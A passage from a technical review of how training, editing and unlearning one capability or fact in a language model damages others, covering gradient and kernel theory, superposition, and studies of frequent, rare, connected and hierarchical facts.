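The symmetry assumes that both steps use the same $\eta$, but a fair comparison usually matches the effect on the target instead. A step on A lowers A's own loss by about $\eta\lvert g_A\rvert^2$, where $\lvert g_A\rvert$ is the length of A's gradient. If A's gradient is three times as long as B's, B needs a step size nine times as large to lower its own loss by the same amount. Its effect on A is then nine times A's effect on B. The capability with the longer gradient is damaged more because its loss is more sensitive to movement of the parameters. If both steps instead move the parameters the same distance, as when training clips both gradients to the same length, the ratio is three.

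Damage also depends on the number of training steps. If a run keeps moving in roughly one direction, the first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the curvature term grows with its square. A curvature term that is 1% as large as the first term after one step therefore equals it after 100. However, step counts from different training methods are not comparable. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to solve jigsaw puzzles. After 200 steps of supervised training on the answers, its score for locating objects in images fell from 88.8 to 6.1. After 27,360 steps of reinforcement learning, with a learning rate ten times lower, the score was still 88.4, and the model solved more puzzles (66% against 53%). Some of the supervised model's drop may reflect a change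 in how it answers rather than lost ability, since scores fell especially far on tests with an answer format similar to the puzzles'.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, can break the symmetry even in the first step. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Early in training, this amounts to keeping only the sign of each entry, so the first-order effect of A on B becomes $-\eta\,g_B\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_A)$. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the resulting influence of one example on another is asymmetric.

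In a two-parameter model with $g_A=(4,1)$ and $g_B=(1,-2)$, the dot product is 2, so a plain gradient descent step on either capability lowers the other's loss by the same amount. Under the sign rule, a step on A moves both parameters equally and raises B's loss by $\eta$, while a step on B lowers A's loss by $3\eta$. The losses are the same in both cases, so the asymmetry comes from the update rule. If both runs rescaled the parameters in the same fixed way, the effects would still be equal. Adam can make them unequal because its rescaling depends on the gradients of the task being trained.

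Adam also shortens the period in which a first-order description works. Su and Zhang nudged a model's parameters during fine-tuning and measured the effect on its answers. The effect stayed proportional to the size of the nudge throughout a 40-step run under plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps under Adam.

### Two capabilities that share a feature

Suppose a model is at a minimum of both losses. Both gradients are zero, so the first-order term vanishes in both directions. Ordinary training on A or B would leave the parameters unchanged, but an edit or an unlearning method can still move them. If they move by a small $\delta$, B's loss changes by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_B\,\delta$. This cannot be negative at a minimum, so the movement harms B or leaves it unchanged.

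Let one parameter control feature 1 and another control feature 2. Capability B uses only feature 1, and capability A uses both:

$$H_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving the features by $x$ and $y$ therefore raises B's loss by $2x^2$ and A's by $2x^2+2y^2$. An intervention succeeds if it raises its target's loss by 2.

| Target | Movement of features 1 and 2 | Rise in A's loss | Rise in B's loss |
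|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| A, moving both features equally | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |
| A, moving only feature 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

*Invented example: the damage from removing one of two capabilities that share a feature.*

Removing B always damages A by at least 2, because A uses everything that B uses. Removing A can damage B by anything from 0 to 2, depending on the direction. A's loss rises equally fast in every direction, so gradient ascent from a small random nudge does not favor feature 2, whereas a method that also trained on a retain set containing B would. The example contains both a directional asymmetry that no method can remove and a difference between methods applied to the same target.

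Ding and colleagues report a possible real case. Question-answering training lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points, but in the reverse order, mathematics training lowered the question-answering score only from 63.3 to 63.0, even though it ran for more than twice as many steps. They suggest that the mathematics update mostly avoided the directions to which question answering is sensitive.

The scores exaggerate the contrast, because training had raised question answering by only 2.7 points and mathematics by 23.3. Mathematics lost 28% of its gain, and question answering lost 12% of its gain. The mathematics model had also trained on code first, each training order was run only once, and the curvature measurements covered only the mathematics loss function. In a Phi model, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points.

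Ding and colleagues also identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that training on each domain changed most. Any two domains shared less than 19% of these neurons, but mathematics and question answering shared 51.5% of their most active neurons. Training on one domain can therefore harm another by changing neurons that the other uses, even if training on the other changes different neurons. Both overlaps are symmetric. A directional measure would compare the neurons that mathematics training changes with those that question answering uses, and then the reverse.

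### Equal shifts, unequal scores

The fragile-test problem arises even for single answers. Suppose that changing either capability, A or B, lowers the margins of the other's answers by 0.5. An answer in A with a margin of 0.2 falls to −0.3 and becomes wrong, while an answer in B with a margin of 2.0 falls to 1.5 and stays correct. A test of these answers would show that changing B harms A but changing A does not harm B, even though both margins fell by the same amount.

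The shifts can be unequal even when the effects on the losses are equal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) treats this more generally by applying a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) to the first token of an answer. The formula gives the change in log-probability as a product of three factors. One depends on the error on the trained example, one on the overlap between the two examples' gradients, and one on the current probabilities for the tested example.

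With only two possible answers the formula becomes simple. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the correct answers, and let $k$ be the dot product of the gradients of the two margins. To first order,

$$\text{training on A moves B's margin by } \eta(1-p_A)k,$$
$$\text{training on B moves A's margin by } \eta(1-p_B)k.$$

Training on either answer changes the other's log-probability by $\eta(1-p_A)(1-p_B)k$, as the symmetry requires. But if $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.6, training on B moves A's margin four times as far as training on A moves B's, because the less certain answer has the larger error and so produces the larger update. In this case, A's larger starting margin (2.2, compared with 0.4 for B) largely offsets the difference.

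### Forgetting in the kernel theory

A full training run is harder to analyse than one step because the gradients change during the run. Theorists avoid this problem by studying networks so wide that training barely changes the gradients of their outputs. Such a network behaves like a linear model that represents each input $x$ by the gradient $\phi(x)$ of the output. The dot product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a plain gradient step on one input changes the output for the other.

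Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used this to derive an exact expression for forgetting. If a network learns A and then B, the total squared change in its predictions on A is

$$F_A=\lVert\Sigma_A\,O_{AB}\,M_B\,r_B\rVert^2.$$

The rightmost term, $r_B$, is the error on B that remains after the network has learned A. $M_B$ converts that error into a movement of the parameters. The overlap matrix $O_{AB}$ compares the main directions of the two tasks' gradients, and $\Sigma_A$ measures how strongly the predictions on A respond to movement along A's directions.

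Reversing the order of the tasks only transposes the overlap matrix, so its singular values, the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' directions, stay the same. The other three factors can change. Suppose each task has a single example, with gradients of length 2 for A and 1 for B at an angle of 60 degrees, and learning either task leaves an error of 1 on the other. Without weight decay, learning B after A changes A's prediction by $2\times0.5\times1=1$, while learning A after B changes B's prediction by $1\times0.5\times\tfrac12=0.25$. The squared changes are 1 and 0.0625, so forgetting is 16 times as large for A as for B, even though the overlap is the same.

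According to the formula, training on B causes no forgetting if the network already predicts B perfectly after learning A, because $r_B$ is then zero.

Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting becomes more likely as two tasks align. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, disagree, and trace the conclusion to an upper bound that is too loose. They study a linear model with more parameters than each task needs, so many settings of the weights fit a task perfectly. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits it. If the model learns A and then B once each, the worst-case average error over both tasks is

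$$\frac12\max_i\,\cos^2\theta_i\,(1-\cos^2\theta_i),$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the nonzero principal angles between the tasks. At 10 degrees this is 0.015, at 45 degrees it is 0.125, and at 80 degrees it is 0.015 again. Tasks at a small angle overlap heavily, but learning the first leaves little of the second to learn. Tasks near a right angle have plenty left to learn but little overlap. The damage is greatest in between, where both factors are substantial.

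The result changes when training alternates between the tasks repeatedly. After ten rounds, the worst case at 45 degrees is practically zero, while at 10 degrees it is still 0.008. Avoiding similar tasks can therefore be good advice for a developer who alternates between them but bad advice for one who trains on each once.

Evron and colleagues also prove that a model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Neither this condition nor the worst-case forgetting at a given angle depends on which task is trained first. For particular tasks, the amount forgotten can still differ between the two orders, because it depends on how much is left to learn after the first task and how much a change in the weights affects the forgotten task.

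All of this assumes one setting of the weights can fit both tasks. Editing and unlearning often break that assumption because they require the model to give a different or worse answer to a question it already answers. In the two-feature example, B's single direction lies inside the space A uses, so the angle is zero and Evron's theorem predicts no forgetting when the model learns compatible versions of A and B. But removing B still damaged A. Close alignment may well be the most dangerous case for unlearning, as Doan and colleagues suggested, but Evron's theorem does not settle whether it is.

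### How well the kernel theory fits language models

These results are theorems about linear models or networks whose kernel stays fixed, but real language models have finite width and their kernels change. Malladi and colleagues tested fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that it often followed the kernel theory when the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. They also prove that fine-tuning can follow the theory in infinitely wide pretrained networks if the network already solves the task almost perfectly.

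*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a large language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays remarkably stable. If so, the overlap between two tasks could remain informative even when the predicted amount of damage is wrong. This conjecture is reasonable, but no theorem yet shows how to predict forgetting in a large model from the overlap. The theoretical gap is wider for Adam. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that, with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam's training in general, including its later stages.

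### Superposition

One proposed source of overlap is a shortage of dimensions. Models seem to represent many properties of their input, called features, as directions in a layer's activation space. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the use of these overlapping directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions.

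Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. If the features were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

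Sharing dimensions saves space but makes features interfere with each other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so an update that shifts activations along one feature's direction changes each neighbour's reading by 31% as much. A feature with its own dimension would not be affected. The network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, because they are seldom active together and it can filter out small disturbances.

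As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share directions first. Rare knowledge might be more exposed to damage for a similar reason. A rare feature contributes little to the total loss, so training may also give it a shared direction. This step from unimportant to rare features is an inference, because these experiments mainly varied importance and gave all the features in a network the same sparsity. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports part of the inference with toy models in which more frequent features tended to be better represented.

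Superposition explains why some features are exposed more easily than it explains why damage between two features is asymmetric, since the overlap between their directions is mutual. The damage can still be asymmetric if one feature is represented more strongly than the other. If a common feature has a direction of length 1 and a rare one has a direction of length 0.5, again with a cosine of 0.31, each disturbs the other's reading by 0.155. That is about 16% of the common feature's own signal, which is 1, but 62% of the rare feature's, which is 0.25. It is unclear how often this happens, because most features in the 2025 toy models had a length close to either 0 or 1.

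A more direct test of forgetting gives the idea qualified support. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sequence of artificial tasks while replaying some old examples. They tracked the length of each feature's direction and its overlap with the others. The features that shrank fastest were weakly represented and overlapped heavily with others. Strongly represented features mostly kept their length even when the overlap was large.

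Sparser features overlapped more, as Elhage and colleagues had found, but they also tended to have stronger representations, so sparsity raised one risk factor and lowered the other. The experiment compared whole datasets of different sparsity, so it does not show how rare and common features compare within the same network. A feature's length is also only an indirect measure of what the network can still do.

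The claim that superposition makes rare knowledge fragile remains a conjecture for large language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) develops the link between superposition and forgetting, based on the view that features compete for limited representational space.

If capabilities interfere because they compete for limited space in a model, larger models should suffer less. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this by occasionally inserting examples of a rare task into ordinary training text. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine between the gradients from the ordinary text and the rare task averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. These figures measure overlap rather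 than damage, since a positive cosine means that training on ordinary text would help the rare task. But the smaller spread means that a typical step on ordinary text helped or harmed the rare task less in the larger model.

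## Are frequent and well-connected facts harder to remove or easier to damage?

Facts that appeared often in the training data are harder to remove than rare ones. Well-connected facts seem to be harder to remove with one unlearning method and more damaged by another. There is much less evidence on whether rare facts are the first to be damaged when a developer changes something else.

How hard a fact is to remove depends on how it responds as the target of training, whereas how easily it is damaged depends on how it responds as a bystander, a fact the developer did not mean to change. These can differ, as the formula for two possible answers shows. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for a common fact and 0.80 for a rare one. Gradient ascent lowers a target's margin at a rate proportional to $1-p$, so if the two facts' gradients are equally long, the rare fact's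 margin falls 20 times as fast at first. The common fact's margin also starts higher, at 4.6 compared with 1.4. But if both facts are bystanders and overlap equally with the target, their margins fall by the same amount, because the rate depends on the target's probability, and the common fact's only remaining advantage is its larger starting margin.

### Common facts are harder to remove

To control how often facts appeared in training, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people, all from the less frequent group. By the end of training, the models scored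 about 80% on questions about the remaining people, both frequent and less frequent, so accuracy could drop by a similar amount in either group.

The researchers then removed one kind of detail at a time by training on questions and answers. They tested the model with questions and by asking it to complete a biography. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, the question score fell below 20% for both groups, but the biography score stayed about 20 points higher for the common people than for the rare ones, so a test that used only questions would have missed most of the effect of frequency.

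Common facts were also harder to remove in the larger models and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Training the models to answer "I don't know" left the biography score at 98% or more for both groups. Larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened with model size. This looks like the early stage of forgetting that Luo, Lee and colleagues observed, in which a model's output changes long before its representations do.

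The common people's biographies also came in more varied wording, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of repetition. But *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that facts learned from several paraphrases are easier to unlearn. Varied wording would then have made the common people's facts easier to remove, so repetition is the more likely reason they were harder to remove.

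Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public. They counted how often a question's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the corpus, then removed either common or rare facts from the model.

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
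| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

*Co-occurrences in OLMo's training corpus, from Krishnan and colleagues. The ratios are calculated from the medians.*

For the same loss of general ability, the model's accuracy on paraphrased questions fell less for common facts than for rare ones. Even when the model stopped answering questions about common facts, it could still recognise the answers. On a test that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" after a question and its correct answer, the score for common facts never fell below 99%. The score for rare facts fell further.

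The measured collateral damage also depended on the type of test. After unlearning, the model wrote worse answers to unrelated questions, but its scores did not fall on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which compare the probabilities of given options. A developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed this damage.

The real facts differ in how well connected they are as well as in frequency. China, whose capital is Beijing, is linked to far more subjects in the corpus than Aruba is. The counts can also be misleading. The authorship of *Othello* is in the rare group, with 128 co-occurrences, because the search used the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. The invented biographies avoid both problems, so the two experiments are more convincing together.

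It is less clear how frequency makes a fact harder to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reports that examples that are hard to unlearn rely on deeper connections in the network than easy ones do. Frequency may make a fact harder to remove by making it rely on deeper connections, or depth may be a separate cause.

### Connected facts and the choice of method

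Shah, Hu and Le, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's connections to other facts predict its survival. They built one graph from the seven Harry Potter books, linking entities that appear in the same chapter, and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They call connectedness entanglement, and their main measure scores a prompt $x$ by the entities it names:

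$$\text{DWIS}(x,R)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}.$$

$N_x$ is the set of entities in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times entity $n$ appears in the prompt, and $R$ is a set of central entities, such as the main characters. The number of hops is the distance in the graph from $n$ to the nearest member of $R$. A prompt in which Harry and a minor character two hops away each appear once would score $1+0.72=1.72$.

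The score describes a prompt rather than a stored fact, and it depends heavily on how many names the prompt contains, since even an entity three hops away adds 0.61. One example has a score of 71.2, which would require at least 72 mentions in the prompt under this formula. The score may instead use frequencies from the source text, in which case it mixes connectedness with frequency.

They wrote 300 prompts for the senators, took 300 from earlier work for Harry Potter, and added three more persuasive versions of each. They tested OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B before and after two kinds of unlearning. WHP, named after the 2023 paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to continue the forget set's prompts with generic text. GA+KL uses gradient ascent on the forget set, with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. They used other language models, calibrated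 against human ratings, to score how factual the answers were.

| Model | Correlation between score and factual recall | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | 15–26% |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 3–11% |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2–6% |

*Ranges across two domains and four models, from Shah and colleagues. The last column squares the correlations.*

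The correlation changed sign under GA+KL for all eight combinations of model and domain. Suppressing every answer equally would have weakened the correlation but not reversed it. Shah and colleagues propose that a connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts also damages it. They think WHP overrides the model's output and leaves the underlying associations intact.

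The first-order model makes the first part of this plausible. One pass of gradient ascent over the forget set lowers the log-probability of fact $i$ by about

$$\eta\sum_j g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where the sum runs over all the facts in the set. If the fact's own term is 1 and 20 related facts each add 0.1, the total is 3, so the fact falls three times as fast as an isolated one. But WHP also trains on many related prompts, so shared parameters alone do not explain the difference between the methods. One possible reason is that WHP's updates shrink once the model gives the generic continuation, while gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The study did not measure gradients or changes in the parameters, so it cannot confirm either part of the mechanism.

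The two methods also differed in strength, with WHP lowering factual recall on direct questions by 5 to 30 points and GA+KL by 27 to 42. For the senators, WHP lowered the largest model's recall by only 5 points, so it is unsurprising that much of the original correlation remained there. Comparing the methods at the same loss of recall would show whether the reversal comes from the kind of unlearning or only the amount.

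### What the rewritten prompts test

To test for causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores and put them to the same unlearned models.

| Original prompts | Change in score | Factual recall after WHP | Factual recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | Raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score | Lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

*Recall with the original and rewritten prompts, from Shah and colleagues. Each row covers 100 prompts per domain.*

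All four changes are large and in the direction the correlations predict. But the rewrites also change the cues that help a model retrieve a fact. One replaces a sentence about Hermione protecting her friends with one that names the spell, two companions, the place and the battle. Another replaces four senators' names with "several senators". The stored facts and their connections are the same before and after the rewrite, so the experiment shows that wording affects recall in an unlearned model. It does not show whether connectedness made a fact easier or harder to remove.

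Two other results fit poorly with the proposed reversal. Among the original prompts, high-scoring ones had better recall under GA+KL than low-scoring ones (0.37 compared with 0.13), although the overall correlation was negative. Prompts rewritten to appeal to authority had the highest average scores of the four versions, yet under GA+KL their recall was 5 to 17 points higher than that of the original prompts in every model and domain. The correlations don't capture this difference because they compare prompts only within each version.

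*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) offers a partial parallel. After NPO was applied to Qwen3-8B, the model's scores fell furthest on the two types of question it had originally answered best. They dropped from 51.0% to 1.7% for names and from 52.6% to 3.8% for genres, while questions about family still scored 31.0%. However, the study grouped facts by type rather than by connectedness, and the other methods affected the types more evenly.

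### Predicting which target facts survive

Shah and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a prompt factually after unlearning. The inputs were all available before unlearning: the graph measures, the unlearning method, the model's size, the domain and the style of the prompt. On held-out prompts, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.834, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen factual case above a randomly chosen non-factual one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

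The AUC of 0.834 probably overstates how well the classifier would work for a developer who has already chosen a model and a method. The data mix original and unlearned models of several sizes, so a classifier can do well partly by learning that original models and larger models recall more. It may be much worse at ranking facts within one unlearned model, which is what the developer needs. Shah and colleagues also tested a simpler classifier, which had an AUC of 0.799 when trained and tested on both Harry Potter and senators. Its AUC was 0.69 when it was trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators, and 0.65 in the other direction.

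The classifier predicts which target facts will survive, so low predicted recall means successful removal rather than collateral damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) instead measures damage to information outside the forget set, and reports that this damage decreases with distance from that set.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Many unlearning studies fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, as Farashah and colleagues did with invented authors. These facts may be unusually easy to remove. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared such facts with pretrained knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that take images and text. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented examples.

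Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge of invented facts collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge of real people and places declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. Frequency could explain this, because the models had probably seen the real people and places many more times. But the models had also learned the invented facts most recently, and through LoRA, the same kind of update used to remove them.

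Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why removing pretrained knowledge should harm a model more than removing fine-tuned knowledge. Restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning removes the fine-tuned knowledge and leaves the model no worse than it was at that point. This requires a saved copy of those parameters, and it also undoes anything useful the model learned in the same fine-tuning.

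No earlier version exists to restore for pretrained knowledge, so the parameters must move somewhere new. Let $\gamma$ be the required fall in the target's score and $K$ the most that the score can change per unit of movement. The parameters must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose that the score for retained knowledge can rise at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ at the starting point, and that it also curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. The loss of retained knowledge is then at least

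$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

provided that $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/(2K)$. With $\gamma=2$, $K=4$, $\mu=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, the parameters must move by at least 0.5, and the loss is at least 0.075.

The result depends on the assumption about curvature, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong. If even one direction leaves retained knowledge unharmed, the assumption fails. In the earlier example of two capabilities that share a feature, removing A by moving only feature 2 did not harm B. The proof therefore applies only if pretrained knowledge is entangled in every direction, which it does not establish.

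The damage to retained concepts varied widely between methods. SCRUB trains a model to disagree with a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. On multiple-choice questions about images, it lowered Qwen's score from 88.8% to 3.1% on the concepts to be removed, but only from 86.7% to 84.1% on retained concepts. NPO lowered both scores by about 20 points. After SCRUB, however, Qwen still answered 41.2% of the text-only questions about the removed concepts correctly, so incomplete removal may partly explain why retained concepts suffered so little damage. These results cover only real concepts, so they do not show whether removing fine-tuned knowledge would have done less damage.

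### Do rare bystanders suffer first?

There are good reasons to expect rare facts to be more fragile than common ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that common facts produce consistent gradients during pretraining, while rare facts produce sparse and variable ones. Rare facts may therefore have smaller margins, and superposition might make them more fragile still. But to test this directly, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on other material and compare how well it retains the common and rare facts it already knew.

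Studies of forgetting during fine-tuning mostly do not compare frequent or well-connected facts with other facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) teaches models new facts and measures forgetting only on old facts that the model knew very well. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracks whether a model forgets pairs of biological terms and identifiers that it already knew. The model forgot pairs included in the fine-tuning data at about a tenth of the rate of pairs left out. This shows that rehearsal protects facts, but it does not show whether frequency does.

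Harmon and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models and found that between 11.7% and 16.5% of answers about culture changed from right to wrong after instruction tuning, compared with 6.7% to 8.5% across all tests. However, their subject groups mix common and rare facts, so frequency may have nothing to do with the difference.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) provides the closest evidence. It compares models fine-tuned on questions about more popular and less popular facts. The choice of training questions hardly affected answers about the most popular facts, but it had a larger effect on answers about less popular ones. Training on unpopular facts gave worse results than training on popular ones, and even a random half of the data gave much better results than the unpopular half. Knowledge of rare facts therefore seems more sensitive to fine-tuning. However,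 the paper compares fine-tuned models with each other, so it does not show how many rare facts each model lost during fine-tuning, or whether the model still stored them but failed to retrieve them.

The invented biographies of Krishnan and colleagues would allow a cleaner test of whether frequency protects facts that nobody meant to change. In their study, unlearning employers with gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about bystanders (people outside the forget and retain sets) by about 25%, but lowered biography completion by only about 10%. These bystanders were all rare, so the test would need an added group of common bystanders with similar starting scores and equal overlap with the target.

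Being connected to many other facts may weaken the protection a fact gets from being common. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that pretrained models retain facts much better than models without pretraining, but that learning a new fact still weakens older, closely related ones. A common fact often has more related facts than a rare one, so training on other subjects may disturb it more often, even if each disturbance is less likely to change the answer.

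## Does damage to general knowledge reach specific knowledge more than the reverse?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect damage to general knowledge to reach specific knowledge more than the reverse, but no study has yet shown this in a language model. The hypothesis is that specific skills depend on general ones. Long division requires subtraction, for example, so a model that lost subtraction should also get worse at long division, while a model that lost long division could still subtract. In the earlier example of two capabilities that share a feature, removing the simpler capability likewise always harmed the one that needed more.

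Specific knowledge might also just be more fragile, whatever a developer changes. People with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, usually lose specific knowledge first. A patient may still recognise a robin as an animal after forgetting what kind of animal it is. But the disease does not selectively damage general knowledge, so this pattern does not show that damage spreads from general to specific knowledge.

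### What the theory of hierarchical learning predicts

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes a network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The paper derives this order mathematically for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them.

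A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a network learns about a bird, a fish, a tree and a flower. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. These data break down into four independent patterns: what all the items share, animal against plant, bird against fish, and tree against flower. Their strengths $s$ (the singular values of the data) are $\sqrt7$, $\sqrt3$, 1 and 1. In a two-layer linear network with suitable small starting weights, the learned strength $a$ of each pattern follows

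$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of training. Broad patterns are stronger because more properties reflect them, so the network learns them sooner. If every $a$ starts at 0.01, the animal–plant pattern reaches half its final strength in about 65% of the time that the bird–fish pattern needs.

In this equation each pattern grows independently, so learning one first does not mean that the others depend on it. But the network can use several patterns to predict a single property. For example, it predicts that the bird flies partly from what distinguishes birds from fish and partly from what distinguishes animals from plants.

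| Pattern removed | Error on "moves" | Error on "flies" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal against plant | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bird against fish | 0.00 | 0.50 |

*Invented example: squared error, summed over the four items, after removing one pattern from a trained network.*

Removing the general pattern damages the specific property, but removing the specific pattern leaves the general property intact. This asymmetry comes from the structure of the knowledge. However, a developer could remove the general fact by changing only the output weights for "moves", which would not affect "flies". The theory therefore predicts damage to specific knowledge when an intervention disturbs a shared distinction, not whenever it changes a general fact.

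The example also shows why specific knowledge may be more fragile. The bird differs from the fish in two of the seven properties and from the tree in four, so random errors would confuse the bird with the fish before they confused it with the tree. A test of the hypothesis has to separate this fragility from damage that spreads from general to specific knowledge.

### Editing facts at three levels

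In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo and colleagues tested how changes spread through a hierarchy of knowledge. They used GPT-4o to build knowledge graphs for biology, economics, history and physics, each with broad concepts at the root, narrower topics at an intermediate level and specific cases at the leaves. Each subject's questions concern one central fact, such as the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953. A root question is about what the double helix is, an intermediate one is about how it changed molecular biology, and a leaf one is about how it affected forensic science.

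The levels are not always distinct. One example question for the root asks for the year of the discovery, but the instructions to GPT-4o give the same fact as an example of a leaf.

The researchers applied an editor, AlphaEdit, and an unlearning method, ReLearn, to one level at a time, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. In this set-up, ReLearn also trained the model on a replacement fact, so both methods were meant to install a new answer.

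For the set $Q$ of related questions, Luo and colleagues define two measures, the collateral change ratio (CCR) and residual retention (RR):

$$\text{CCR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x),p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad
\text{RR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_{\theta'}(x)=y_\theta(x)\big].$$

CCR is the average distance $d$ between the model's predictions before and after the change, and RR is the share of answers that stayed the same. A high CCR after editing indicates that the edit altered facts it should not have (over-spreading). A high RR after unlearning indicates that related facts survived when they should have changed (under-spreading). If $d$ only records whether an answer changed, CCR equals $1-\text{RR}$, so the two measures contain the same information.

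The researchers estimated over-spreading by the share of multi-hop questions the edited model answered wrongly, and under-spreading by the share it answered correctly. A model could appear to over-spread just because it had never been able to answer those questions. Neither measure separates facts more general than the target from more specific ones, so neither can show whether damage spreads from general knowledge to specific knowledge or the reverse.

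Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify failures in open-ended answers.

| Failure | Editing (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-spreading | 35 | 15 |
| Under-forgetting | 20 | 35 |
| Contradictory answers | 30 | 12 |
| Damage to unrelated tasks | 18 | 10 |
| Worse instruction following | 22 | 18 |
| More invented facts | 5 | 4 |

*Share of observed failures, from Luo and colleagues. Under-forgetting means that the old answer survives.*

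The contrast between editing and unlearning may arise because the unlearning was weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, increasing the unlearning data from 1 example to 10,000 changed the score on the targeted subject by at most one question in 24, at every level. Unlearning that barely changes its target has little effect to spread to other knowledge. But unlearning can also do more damage than editing. When the researchers changed five facts in succession, accuracy on the first fell from 54.2% to 27.2% under unlearning, but only from 55.0% to 53.5% under editing.

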